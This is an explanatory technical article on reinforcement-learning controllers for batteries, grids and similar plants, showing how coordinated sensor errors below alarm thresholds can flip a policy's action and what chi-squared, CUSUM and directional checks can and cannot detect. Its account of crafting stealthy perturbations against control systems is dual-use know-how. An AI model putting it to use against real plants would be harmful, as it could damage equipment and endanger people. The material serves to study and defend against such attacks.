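# Learned controllers that change action under sensor errors too small to trigger an alarm

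## Learned controllers, sensor noise and alarm thresholds

A feedback controller is a device or program that regulates a physical system by repeatedly measuring it and choosing an action. Examples include thermostats, voltage regulators, and the controllers that run pumps in a water treatment plant. Engineers traditionally wrote the rule that turns measurements into actions by hand, or derived it from equations. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns the rule by trial and error. Researchers have trained such networks to schedule batteries and regulate voltage on power grids.

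Every sensor reading contains some random error, and a faulty or tampered sensor can add more. Engineers can therefore run a second program alongside the controller to predict each reading and raise an alarm when the reading differs too much from the prediction. An error too small to raise the alarm can still change what a learned controller does.

### The feedback loop

A feedback loop has four parts. The plant is the physical system, the sensors measure it, the controller turns the measurements into commands, and the actuators carry out the commands. For example, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, trained controllers on three months of recordings from an office building in Karlsruhe that has solar panels and a battery. The sensors report the building's demand, the solar output, and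 the battery's power and charge level. The controller sets the battery current between 60 amperes of discharge and 60 amperes of charge, and the charging equipment delivers it. The policy is the function that maps readings to actions. Here its inputs also include the weather, the calendar, the electricity price and one-hour forecasts of price and demand.

*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard arrangement, in which each sensor reading goes both to the controller and to a detection block that runs the consistency check. The detection block also receives the controller's commands. An error that enters between the sensor and the controller therefore reaches both the policy and the check. For the battery, the check can compare the charge reading with the charging commands. If the controller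 ordered 30 amperes of charging and six minutes have passed, the battery should hold 3 ampere-hours more than before, and a charge reading that fell instead would be suspicious. The electricity price can't be predicted this way, so a check based on the battery's physics covers only some of the policy's inputs.

Engineers had worked on detecting faults in this way for more than four decades when Urbina and colleagues wrote, but they had designed their methods for equipment failures and accidents. A person who tampers with a sensor can choose the direction of its error, which in a broken sensor depends on the defect.

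### How training produces a policy

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) describes the basic procedure. At each step the learning program observes the state of the system, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, but is not told which action was right. It tries to maximize the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted. In the Karlsruhe study the reward is mostly money. The building earns money for surplus power and pays for what it draws from the grid, and a penalty applies when the controller asks for more charge or discharge than the battery allows.

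One family of methods trains a network to output a score, or Q-value, for each available action. The score estimates the return if the controller takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. After each step, the training program compares the score of the action taken with a better-informed estimate, the reward received plus the discounted best score in the next state, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Early in training, most actions are random, so the program tries actions it would otherwise avoid. After training, the policy picks the action with the highest score. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* (Yin, She and colleagues, 2026) gives about the smallest working example. Its policy reads the hour, the price, the load and the battery's charge level, and chooses between charging, idling and discharging.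 After 300 training runs on a single synthetic day, the policy reduced that day's cost to $180.19, compared with $191.58 without a battery.

A discrete policy of this kind needs a finite list of actions. Butt and colleagues gave their score-based controller thirteen actions, while their five other algorithms set the current as a continuous quantity. For continuous actions, a network typically outputs either the action itself, as a single number, or the centre and width of a bell curve from which the controller draws the action. Training then shifts the output towards actions that led to higher returns.

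Discrete and continuous policies respond differently to input errors. In a discrete policy, the scores change gradually with the readings, but the chosen action jumps when one score overtakes another. A continuous policy's output has no true jumps, but it can change so steeply over a narrow range of readings that the effect is much the same. Some controllers combine the two. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), the network outputs continuous numbers, and a fixed rule converts some into on/off commands for capacitor banks and scales the rest into power settings for batteries. The capacitor commands jump at the rule's cut-off, as they would in a discrete policy.

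The basic training objective includes only the return, so a policy that switches actions abruptly scores as well as one that switches gradually if their returns are equal.

### Noise, residuals and false alarms

Measurement noise is the natural random error of a sensor, and its standard deviation σ gives its typical size. The residual at time k is the difference between the reading and the prediction:

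r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

Because the prediction also has errors, the residual varies somewhat more than the sensor noise. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, predict with a Kalman filter, a standard method that corrects a model's running estimate with each new reading. The variance of their residual is the variance of the sensor noise plus a term for the uncertainty in the filter's estimate of the plant's state. For example, if a charge sensor has a σ of 1 percentage point and the prediction has an independent standard error of 0.5 points, the residual has a standard deviation of about 1.12 points. When the prediction is nearly exact, the residual's standard deviation is about σ.

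The simplest consistency check is the stateless test, which judges each reading on its own. It raises an alarm when |r(k)| ≥ τ, where the threshold τ is commonly set at three standard deviations. For noise that follows the bell curve, that limit gives about 27 false alarms in 10,000 samples, according to notes on quality control from Auburn University. A sensor read once a second produces 86,400 readings a day, so with no fault it would still trigger about 230 false alarms a day, or one every six minutes. According to industry guidelines summarised by Chemical Engineering, an operator can manage at most about 12 new alarms an hour over the long run, and this one sensor would account for roughly 80% of them.

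So the operator has to raise the threshold. At 4σ the same sensor gives five or six false alarms a day, and at 5σ about one every three weeks. These figures are illustrative and assume bell-shaped noise, which a real plant may not have. No threshold eliminates false alarms, because bell-shaped noise has no largest value, as *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (2019) points out. Raising the threshold also lets larger real errors pass without an alarm. Noise therefore limits how low the threshold can be set before alarms become too frequent for anyone to act on.

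In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues argue for measuring false alarms by the expected time between them instead of by their rate. A rate of 0.1% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the check makes a decision, and some checks make decisions at irregular intervals. A low rate can also mislead because, if attacks are rare, most alarms will still be false.

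A plant with many sensors needs a way to judge all the residuals at once. The chi-squared test combines them into one number:

z(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k)

Here r(k) is the list of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each residual normally varies and which ones vary together. When the residuals are independent, z is the sum of their squares, each divided by its own variance. Without faults or attacks, z averages m, the number of sensors, and follows the chi-squared distribution, so the engineer can choose a false-alarm rate and look up the threshold that produces it. For one sensor at the 3σ rate, the threshold is 3², or 9. For ten sensors at the same rate, for example, it rises to about 26.9 because the sum includes noise from all ten. The test covers many sensors but doesn't use past residuals, so it too is stateless.

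A cumulative test (CUSUM) adds memory. It keeps a running sum:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b)

The sum S starts at zero. When it exceeds its own threshold τ, the check raises an alarm and resets the sum. The constant b allows for normal noise and has to exceed the average size of the residual in normal operation; otherwise noise alone would eventually trigger an alarm. Suppose a reading stays 2σ away from its prediction. A stateless test with a 3σ threshold never raises an alarm. A CUSUM with b = 1σ and τ = 10σ gains 1σ per reading and raises an alarm at the eleventh. But a residual that stays at or below b never adds to the sum, so the CUSUM also misses some persistent errors, though over a narrower range than the stateless test.

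Murguia and Ruths run the same recursion on z instead of |r|, which gives a CUSUM for many sensors. They prove that the sum stays bounded in normal operation if b is larger than m. Setting b just above m makes the check more sensitive to attacks and to mistakes in the engineer's model of the noise. There is no simple formula for τ here, so they approximate the running sum by a process with a finite number of levels, calculate the average number of readings before a false alarm, and adjust τ until that number is acceptable.

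In each of these calculations, the engineer sets the threshold from the noise, the model of the plant and a tolerable number of false alarms. The policy is not an input, so the threshold would be the same if a hand-written rule controlled the battery.

### Errors that change the action

A perturbation is an error that someone deliberately adds to the readings that the policy receives. It doesn't change the plant, so the battery holds the same charge while the policy acts on a wrong figure for it. The budget ε is the largest perturbation that a study allows. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) write in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* that the allowed readings are usually defined as a ball of radius ε around the true readings, and that researchers often pick ε by trial.

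The shape of the ball depends on how the size of an error is measured. The two most common measures are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one reading, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If each of 16 readings is off by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.1 and the ℓ2 norm is 0.4, so an error budget needs to specify which norm it uses.

An error budget also means little without its scale. Engineers usually rescale readings before they feed them to a network, so a budget of 0.1 might refer to a tenth of a sensor's full range. For example, if a charge level runs from 0 to 100%, that is 10 percentage points. If the sensor's σ were 1 point, the error would be ten standard deviations, and any of the tests above would catch it at once. A study can thus describe a budget as "small" even though an ordinary alarm would detect errors of that size. A budget is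 relevant here only if it is small in units of σ.

An action flip is a change to a different discrete action, or a reversal of a continuous one, caused by an error in the readings. How easily it happens depends on two quantities. The first is the margin, the amount by which the preferred action's score leads its nearest rival at a given state. The other is how fast the scores change with the readings. A Lipschitz bound L puts a ceiling on that speed:

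‖π(x₁) − π(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all x₁ and x₂

The output of the policy π changes by at most L times the change in its input. If the policy chooses among discrete actions, the bound applies to the scores it gives those actions, because a small change in the scores can switch the chosen action. A policy with a small L is smooth.

As an illustration, suppose the battery controller scores discharging at 5.2 and idling at 5.1, a margin of 0.1, and each score has a Lipschitz bound L. A sensor error of size e can lower the discharging score by at most Le and raise the idling score by at most Le, so the controller can switch to idling only if 2Le is at least 0.1. If L is 0.02 per σ, an error of one σ narrows the margin by at most 0.04, and the controller still discharges. If L is 0.2 per σ, the same error could shift the two scores relative to each other by up to 0.4, four times the margin. L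 describes the worst case, so the second controller might not switch, but the bound doesn't rule out a switch caused by an error of one σ, which is no larger than everyday noise.

A discrete policy can switch actions under a tiny sensor error even if its scores vary smoothly with the readings. If the policy uses more than one action over a continuous range of readings, two scores are equal somewhere in that range, and a tiny error near that point is enough to cause a switch. The scores estimate returns, so where they are accurate, a single wrong choice between two nearly equal actions lowers the return only by about the small difference between their scores. The damaging switches occur where the network's estimates are wrong, where small losses repeat over many steps, or where the scores change so steeply that a small error reverses a large difference between them.

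Steep policies do come out of ordinary training. In 2024 Barbara, Wang and Manchester, in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained a network to swing a simulated pendulum upright with a torque of at most 1 newton-metre in either direction. The resulting policy had sharp boundaries, and on either side of them it applied torque in opposite directions. Training had not gone wrong. Abrupt switching is the best way to swing up a pendulum when the measurements are perfect, and it becomes a weakness only when they are not. (There are ways to smooth such a policy, among them building the network so that its Lipschitz bound cannot exceed a chosen value.)

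More recent measurements show that applying one error budget to every input can have little effect on one sensor but severely reduce performance on another. Chen and colleagues took a trained policy for a simulated one-legged hopping robot and added a constant error to one of its eleven inputs at a time. With no error, the policy scored 3,548 on average. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle barely changed the score, which was 3,584, but an error of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity cut it to 415. The experiment measured lost reward, not action flips, and did not express errors in units of sensor noise, so it cannot show what an alarm would have caught.

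The threshold of a consistency check depends on sensor noise and on how many false alarms operators will tolerate. The policy's margins and Lipschitz bound depend on the reward, the network and the training. These are determined separately from the threshold, so nothing ensures that an error large enough to change the policy's action will also trigger the alarm. It remains an open question how often errors below the threshold change the action, and whether a better check can prevent this or only a smoother policy can.

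## Why a coordinated error smaller than noise can change the action

A learned controller usually combines many sensor readings into a score for each action. Noise in separate sensors partly cancels because some readings are too high and others too low, so the scores move less than the individual errors would suggest. A perturbation can instead push every reading in the direction that favours the rival action, so that the errors add up. It can therefore change the action even if it is smaller than the noise on every sensor.

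### Errors in a linear score

The effect is easiest to calculate for a policy that chooses between two actions and scores each one with a weighted sum of d sensor readings. Only the difference between the two scores matters:

s(y) = w·y + c = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_d y_d + c

Here y is the list of readings, w the list of weights and c a constant. The policy takes the first action when s is positive and the second when it is negative. If s is positive at the true values of the measured quantities, that value of s is the margin. The same description applies to a continuous policy with output s if a change of sign reverses the action, for example from charging a battery to discharging it.

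Suppose every sensor has independent, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. The variances of independent errors add, so the noise in s has variance σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²). Its standard deviation is therefore σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the weights.

Adding a perturbation of ℓ2 length r can change s by at most r‖w‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The change reaches that limit when the error on each sensor is proportional in magnitude to the sensor's weight and has the sign that reduces the margin.

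The squared length of the noise is the sum of d squared errors that average σ² each, so noise typically has a length of about σ√d. It moves the score s by only about σ‖w‖, because most of its length lies in directions that leave the score unchanged. An aligned perturbation of length σ has the same effect and is shorter by a factor of √d.

### An example with 100 sensors

For example, with 100 sensors that each have a weight of 1, ‖w‖ is 10 and noise moves s by about 10σ. If the margin is 4σ‖w‖, or 40σ, noise alone has to move s by four of its standard deviations in the wrong direction to flip the action, which happens in about 3 decisions out of 100,000.

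An error of 0.4σ with the same sign on every sensor lowers s by 100 × 0.4σ = 40σ, which reduces the margin to zero. The action then depends on the remaining noise and flips half the time. The error vector has a length of only 4σ, while ordinary noise has a length of about 10σ.

| Error on each sensor | Length of the perturbation | Margin left, in standard deviations of s | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
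| none | 0 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 0.1σ | 1σ | 3 | 0.13% |
| 0.2σ | 2σ | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.3σ | 3σ | 1 | 16% |
| 0.4σ | 4σ | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 5σ | −1 | 84% |
| 0.7σ | 7σ | −3 | 99.9% |

The effect comes almost entirely from the perturbation's direction. A perturbation of length 4σ in a random direction would move s by only about 4σ and raise the flip rate from 3 to about 10 in 100,000. An aligned perturbation of the same length raises it to 50,000 in 100,000. A chi-squared test on all 100 residuals, set to the false-alarm rate of a 3σ limit, would detect the aligned perturbation in only about one sample in twenty.

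Sensor errors can line up without tampering. If all 100 sensors shared a reference voltage that drifted, their readings could shift together.

### Curved boundaries

A neural network's scores are nonlinear functions of the readings, so the boundary where two scores tie is usually curved, rather than flat as it is for linear scores. Close to the boundary, the linear calculation is still a good approximation if the gradient of the score difference replaces w and the boundary doesn't bend much.

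Researchers worked out the theory for image classifiers, which pick a label the way a discrete policy picks an action. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √d result for linear classifiers. They compared the distance to the boundary with the largest random error that changes the label in no more than a chosen share of cases. For a share of 1%, they showed that this random error is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the distance, or about 3 to 11 times for 100 inputs. In the 100-sensor example, a random error would need a length of about 17σ to flip 1% of decisions without other noise, which is 4.3 times the aligned 4σ. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to length 1. The smallest error that changed the label averaged 0.08, and the random error that the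 classifier tolerated averaged 0.97.

A year later, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries. They measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits at the tightest point, so a flat boundary has a κ of zero. Their theorem also covers errors that can lie only in m directions, drawn at random from the d-dimensional space of readings. If r is the distance to the boundary, the theorem requires

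κ ≤ 0.2 m / (ζ r d)

where ζ is a number that depends on m and on how certain the guarantee should be. When this holds, the smallest error that changes the label within those m directions has a length of about r√(d/m), with high probability. With m = 1 this is the √d result for random noise, and with m = d it is the aligned perturbation. At the largest curvature that the condition allows, the lower bound is 12.5% below its value for a flat boundary and the upper bound 45% above.

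The condition is strict. For example, with readings 4σ from the boundary, 100 sensors, 10 random directions and a guarantee that holds with 80% probability, ζ is about 5 and the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least about 1,000σ. The guarantee is also loose for so few directions. Even with a flat boundary, it places the smallest error between 1.9r and 7r, compared with the estimate of 3.2r. With 250 or more directions, the bounds are within about 15% of the estimate, but few controllers have that many sensors.

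The estimate was much more accurate in the 2016 experiments than the guarantee ensured. The experiments covered three image networks, one of them trained on two datasets, with m ranging from d down to d/100. On average, the smallest error that changed the label was between 1.00 and 1.10 times r√(d/m). The researchers could not measure κ directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where three labels met.

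None of these networks was a controller. Policies often have far fewer inputs, which makes the factor smaller. The simulated hopping robot that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 has eleven inputs, so √d is only 3.3. Their measurements also show that the effect of small errors may be a poor guide to the effect of larger ones. A constant error of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity cut the average return to 415, while errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 reduced it by 2%, 4% and 54%. Up to 0.3, an error in the robot's height did more damage than an equal error in any other input, but at 0.4 an error in angular velocity did more.

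### Altering only some of the sensors

In the 100-sensor example, the factor √(d/m) holds exactly for any m sensors that someone can alter, because the weights are equal. The altered sensors must supply the whole 40σ, so if there are 10 of them, each must move by 4σ. The perturbation is then 12.6σ long, which is longer than ordinary noise. Limits on single sensors would catch this. With noise added, each altered reading has an 84% chance of exceeding a 3σ limit, and the chance that all ten stay below it is about 1 in 100 million. Even with a 5σ limit, at least one of the ten would trigger an alarm in about 82% of samples.

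That protection depends on the equal weights. Suppose instead that the ten altered sensors account for 90% of the sum of squared weights, in equal parts. A perturbation of length 4.2σ then crosses the same four-standard-deviation margin while moving each of the ten sensors by only 1.3σ. A 4σ limit would catch that in about 4% of samples. To judge the risk, engineers therefore need to know both how many sensors someone could alter and how heavily the policy relies on them.

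With a single sensor, a perturbation has no advantage over noise because there are no other readings to coordinate with. Crossing a margin of 4σ‖w‖ takes an error of 4σ, and noise alone produces an error that large in the wrong direction about 3 times in 100,000. Noise therefore flips the action at a known rate. Either this happens often enough for engineers to see it in normal operation, or the error required is large enough for a limit on that sensor to catch.

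A perturbation still has one advantage over noise in this case because it can persist. At a margin of 1σ, noise flips 16% of decisions at scattered times. A constant error of 2σ flips 84% of them, and most of the altered readings still pass a 3σ limit. A policy that reads the last 100 values from one sensor has 100 inputs, so the √d factor applies again, with errors that line up over time.

### Correlated sensors and unequal noise

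Real sensors share some of their noise, and some are noisier than others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, then noise moves s by about √(wᵀΣw) instead of σ‖w‖. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved that for bell-shaped noise with any covariance, the factor √d becomes

√(tr Σ) · ‖w‖ / √(wᵀΣw)

up to constants, where tr Σ is the sum of the sensors' noise variances.

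Correlation can make this factor smaller or larger. If every pair of the 100 sensors had a correlation of 0.5, with equal weights, the shared noise would not cancel, and the standard deviation of s would be about 71σ instead of 10σ. Noise alone would then flip 29% of the decisions of a controller with a margin of 40σ. A margin of four standard deviations would be 284σ, and an aligned perturbation would have to move every sensor by 2.8σ to cross it, so the factor would fall from 10 to 1.4.

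Suppose the policy compares two groups of sensors, with a weight of +1 on fifty of them and −1 on the other fifty. The shared noise cancels in the comparison, so the standard deviation of s is only 7.1σ. A margin of four standard deviations is 28σ, and a coordinated error of 0.28σ on each sensor is enough to cross it. Here the factor is 14. A policy that learns to rely on small differences between sensors that normally match is easier to flip than one that averages them.

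A consistency check can take the correlation into account. If the prediction is accurate enough for the residuals to have the same covariance as the noise, the chi-squared test measures a perturbation e by eᵀΣ⁻¹e. The perturbations of 2.8σ and 0.28σ per sensor both come to 16, as does the original 0.4σ, against an average of 100 for the noise. Rescaling the readings so that their noise becomes independent and equal turns any of these cases back into the original one with different weights. So an aligned perturbation still has a √d advantage over noise when both are measured by eᵀΣ⁻¹e. A check that judges each sensor separately doesn't use the correlation, and 0.28σ is negligible by its measure.

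The same rescaling works when sensors have unequal noise. If each sensor's error is measured in units of its own noise, the shortest perturbation puts an error on sensor i proportional to wᵢσᵢ, so most of the perturbation falls on sensors that are both noisy and heavily weighted. If one such sensor dominates, the problem reduces to the single-sensor case.

When a limit applies to each sensor separately, as in the ℓ∞ norm, and all sensors have equal noise, the relevant factor is the sum of the absolute weights divided by ‖w‖. This is 10 for 100 equal weights and 1 if only one weight is nonzero. Franceschi and colleagues showed that for weights in a random direction, it approaches about 0.8√d as the number of inputs d grows. With 100 such weights, an error of about 0.5σ per sensor would have the same effect relative to noise as an error of 0.4σ with equal weights. A trained policy's effective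 weights also change from state to state. Chen and colleagues note that a robot about to fall is more sensitive to errors than a stable one.

### What a flip costs

An action flip does harm only if the new action is worse. Let Q(x, a) be the true value of action a in state x, which the network's score only estimates. Suppose that each action's value has a Lipschitz bound K with respect to the state. Let a be the best action in the true state x, and let b be the action that looks best from a reading that is wrong by δ. Then:

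Q(x, b) ≥ Q(x + δ, b) − K‖δ‖

Q(x + δ, b) ≥ Q(x + δ, a)

Q(x + δ, a) ≥ Q(x, a) − K‖δ‖

The first and last lines follow from the Lipschitz bound, and the middle line holds because b has the highest value at the reading. Together they imply that choosing b loses at most 2K‖δ‖ at that step.

*Finite Reliability Representations* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) applies this argument to controllers that sort their estimates of the plant's state into groups and choose one action for each group. Within a group, no action's value may vary by more than a set tolerance, which replaces K‖δ‖ in the proof. The paper also shows that if the controller makes an error of this size at every step, the total loss is at most 2K‖δ‖/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward one step later. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 times the maximum loss at one step.

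The inequality also shows where a small error cannot change the action. In *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010) proved that the best action at a state remains the best within a distance of Δ/(2K) of that state, where Δ is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. If the policy's scores are accurate and K is moderate, a small error can therefore change the action only where the two actions have nearly the same value.

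The 100-sensor example shows that the bound can be exact. If the scores are true values and the two actions have opposite weights, w/2 and −w/2, then K is ‖w‖/2, and an error of length 4σ can reduce the value obtained by at most 4σ‖w‖. This equals the margin, which is by definition the value the controller loses by taking the rival action.

Chen and colleagues restate an exact formula from earlier work for the total loss in performance. It takes how much worse each chosen action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, averages this over the states that the perturbed controller visits, with less weight on later states, and divides by 1 − γ. Many flips between nearly equal actions therefore add up to little loss, which fits with simulated controllers whose flips did little harm. But the average can include states that the normal controller would have avoided. A series of flips that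 each do little harm can take the plant to such a state, where the next flip may do much more.

### When the bound on the cost fails

The proof assumes that the policy picks the action with the highest true value, but a trained network has only estimates. If every estimate is within η of the true value, the same steps give a loss of at most 2K‖δ‖ + 2η. The 2η term doesn't shrink with the sensor error. Yoon and Kim find a similar split for learned value estimates, in which smaller groups can reduce one part but only a better network can reduce the other. When someone chooses the error, the perturbed readings may also form a combination that never occurred in training, where η could be much larger than in any test on normal data. Estimates that change sharply with the readings make this worse, because a smaller error can then change the action.

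K itself may also be very large. Rachelson and Lagoudakis derived a bound on it from the reward and the plant, and *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) gives the version for an optimal policy:

K ≤ L_r / (1 − γg)

L_r is the largest rate at which the reward changes with the state, and g is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. Two batteries that differ by one percentage point of charge still differ by one point after the same charging command, until one is full, so g is 1. With γ = 0.99, K is then at most 100 times L_r. If g were 0.9, K would be at most about 9 times L_r. The formula gives no limit once g reaches about 1.01, and g can exceed that for a pendulum balanced upright, because small differences in its angle grow.

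For a policy that isn't optimal, Rachelson and Lagoudakis multiply g by 1 + L, where L is the policy's Lipschitz bound. A steep policy therefore makes it harder to guarantee that its values are smooth. They point out that the values may still be smooth without the guarantee, and that an engineer who can estimate K directly may do better than the formula.

One way around the problem is to bound the loss without K. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) bounds it in terms of how much the sensor error changes the policy's action probabilities. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The loss is at most the square root of the largest divergence, multiplied by √2 (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) and by the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 14,000. Since no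 policy's total loss can exceed 200 times the largest reward, the bound is informative only when the divergence is below about 0.0002. If a policy always picks the top-scoring action, any error that changes the action makes the divergence infinite and the bound uninformative. More recent work has not removed this looseness. A bound that Chen and colleagues proved in 2026 on how far the loss can exceed a chosen tolerance contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million at the same γ.

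The bound on the value lost to a flip also fails where the true values jump. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such jumps are common even when the plant responds smoothly to every action. Its example is a swimmer who moves against a current and earns a reward for reaching the end of the river. The value drops suddenly at each point where the swimmer needs one more stroke to reach the end, so K is infinite. Some randomness in the swimmer's movement turns the jumps into very steep slopes. Chen and colleagues also note that control tasks often violate the assumption of smooth dynamics.

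How much a jump in value between nearby states matters depends on whether the controller can undo a mistake. Gottesman and colleagues proved that the jump is at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of a fixed range, where γ is the discount factor, if the controller can always get from one nearby state to another within k steps and can also stay close to where it is. The range is from the value of receiving the worst reward forever to the best value in the plant. With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 1% for one step and 39% for fifty.

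Near a physical limit, a controller may be unable to undo a mistake. Running a pump for one step too long wastes a little electricity if the tank is half full, but if the tank is full to the brim, it spills water that no later action can recover. The assumption behind the limit on jumps fails there, and an error of any size in the measured level could make the difference between a safe action and a spill.

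Gottesman and colleagues propose replacing K with K_α, the steepest slope between states at least a distance α apart, which is finite whenever the values are bounded. For errors no larger than α, using their estimate in the proof above limits the loss at one step to 2K_α(‖δ‖ + 2α). This bound allows a loss of 4αK_α even as the sensor error approaches zero.

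## What statistical theory says a consistency check can detect

In the 100-sensor example, an error of 0.4σ on every sensor raises the share of flipped decisions from 0.003% to 50%. A common alarm almost always misses this error, while one designed around the policy detects it in about four out of five samples. With smaller margins, even the best possible test fails because the readings contain too little evidence of the error.

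### Two tests on the same 100 readings

The calculations for this example are illustrative and require three assumptions. First, as before, the noise is independent and normally distributed on every sensor. Second, the engineer can predict the true value of each measured quantity exactly, so a residual contains only noise and any perturbation. Third, the engineer knows the policy, which here means the weights w in the score difference s.

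For 100 sensors, an alarm threshold of 149.4 on the chi-squared statistic gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The perturbation only raises the statistic's average from 100 to 116 and the alarm rate to 2.7%.

A directional test looks only at the combination of residuals that moves the score:

D = −w·r / (σ‖w‖)

Here r is the list of residuals, and the minus sign makes D positive when the residuals point towards the rival action. Noise alone gives D a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 3.09 again produces 0.1% false alarms. The perturbation shifts D by 4, so D exceeds the threshold in 82% of samples. The chi-squared test raises about one-thirtieth as many alarms from the same readings, because it also includes noise from 99 directions that have no effect on the action. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate can detect this perturbation more often than D does.

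The directional test catches every flipped decision, because the action flips only when D exceeds the margin of 4, which is above the alarm threshold. In the 18% of samples that don't trigger the alarm, noise has cancelled part of the error and the policy still chooses the right action. Spreading the error differently over the sensors doesn't help an attacker, because any error that lowers the score by 40σ shifts D by the same 4.

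These results are harder to achieve with real controllers. If errors in the prediction moved the score as much as sensor noise does, the detection rate would fall from 82% to about 40%. For a policy with thirteen actions, like the battery controller of Butt and colleagues, the check must test for a switch to any of the other twelve. Splitting the 0.1% false-alarm rate equally among twelve directional tests raises each threshold to about 3.77 and lowers the detection rate to 59%. In a neural network, the weights also change from state to state, so the check has to recompute them at every step.

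*False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies a similar idea to the design of the detector. Its design minimizes the harm that undetected attacks can do, rather than maximizing overall detectability. Some attacks will still be too faint to detect, whichever version of the paper's detector is used.

### The limit on every test

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

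TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)|

P is the distribution of the sensor readings in normal operation, and Q is their distribution under attack. The total variation distance between them is TV = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, where the maximum is over every possible set of readings A. If A is the set of readings that raise an alarm, P(A) is the check's false-alarm rate and Q(A) is its detection rate, so no check's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than TV. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, give the equivalent limit that a check's false-alarm rate and its rate of missed attacks add up to at least 1 − TV.

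The same limit applies to the policy. Let A be the set of readings at which the policy picks the rival action. The probability of A is the ordinary flip rate under normal noise and the new flip rate under attack, so the attack can raise the flip rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of readings. If no test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than one percentage point, the error can raise the flip rate at that step by at most one percentage point. In the 100-sensor example, such an error has a length of at most 0.025σ.

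For Gaussian noise and a perturbation of length δ, measured in units of σ, the distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The 4σ perturbation gives 95%, well above the 50-percentage-point rise in the flip rate. However, the test that reaches 95% has a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. At a plant whose sensors are read once a second, that means about 2,000 false alarms a day, which would lead operators to switch the test off.

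Noise may flip a policy's action in several percent of decisions without anyone treating this as a fault, but a check must keep its false-alarm rate far below that. This difference matters most where margins are small. In each row of the table, the perturbation is just large enough to reduce the margin to zero, so the action flips half the time. Both tests have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Margin, in standard deviations of s | Flips from noise alone | Chi-squared detection rate | Directional detection rate | Share of flips that raise the directional alarm |
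|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.7% | 82% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.8% | 46% | 93% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.3% | 14% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.2% | 6% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 2% | 4% |

At a margin of 1.5, an error of 0.15σ per sensor raises the flip rate from 7% to 50%, and the best test detects the error in about 6% of samples. No test can do better without more false alarms or more readings. Otherwise, the engineer would need quieter sensors or a policy whose margins are larger relative to the noise in its scores.

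### Comparing actions instead of readings

For a linear policy, the score at the actual reading minus the score at the predicted reading equals w·r. An engineer can therefore carry out the directional test by running the policy on both readings and subtracting the second score from the first, without working out any weights.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a consistency check for policies that play five Atari video games. A second network predicts the current video frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy produces one set of action probabilities for the frame it receives and another for the predicted frame. The check sums the absolute differences between the two sets and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. After an alarm, the controller uses the action for the predicted frame.

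The researchers perturbed half of all frames with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.003, which is less than one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They counted a perturbation as a target for detection only if it changed the action. Their check compared favourably with three detectors that examine one image at a time, and the policy kept much of its score even when a large share of frames was perturbed.

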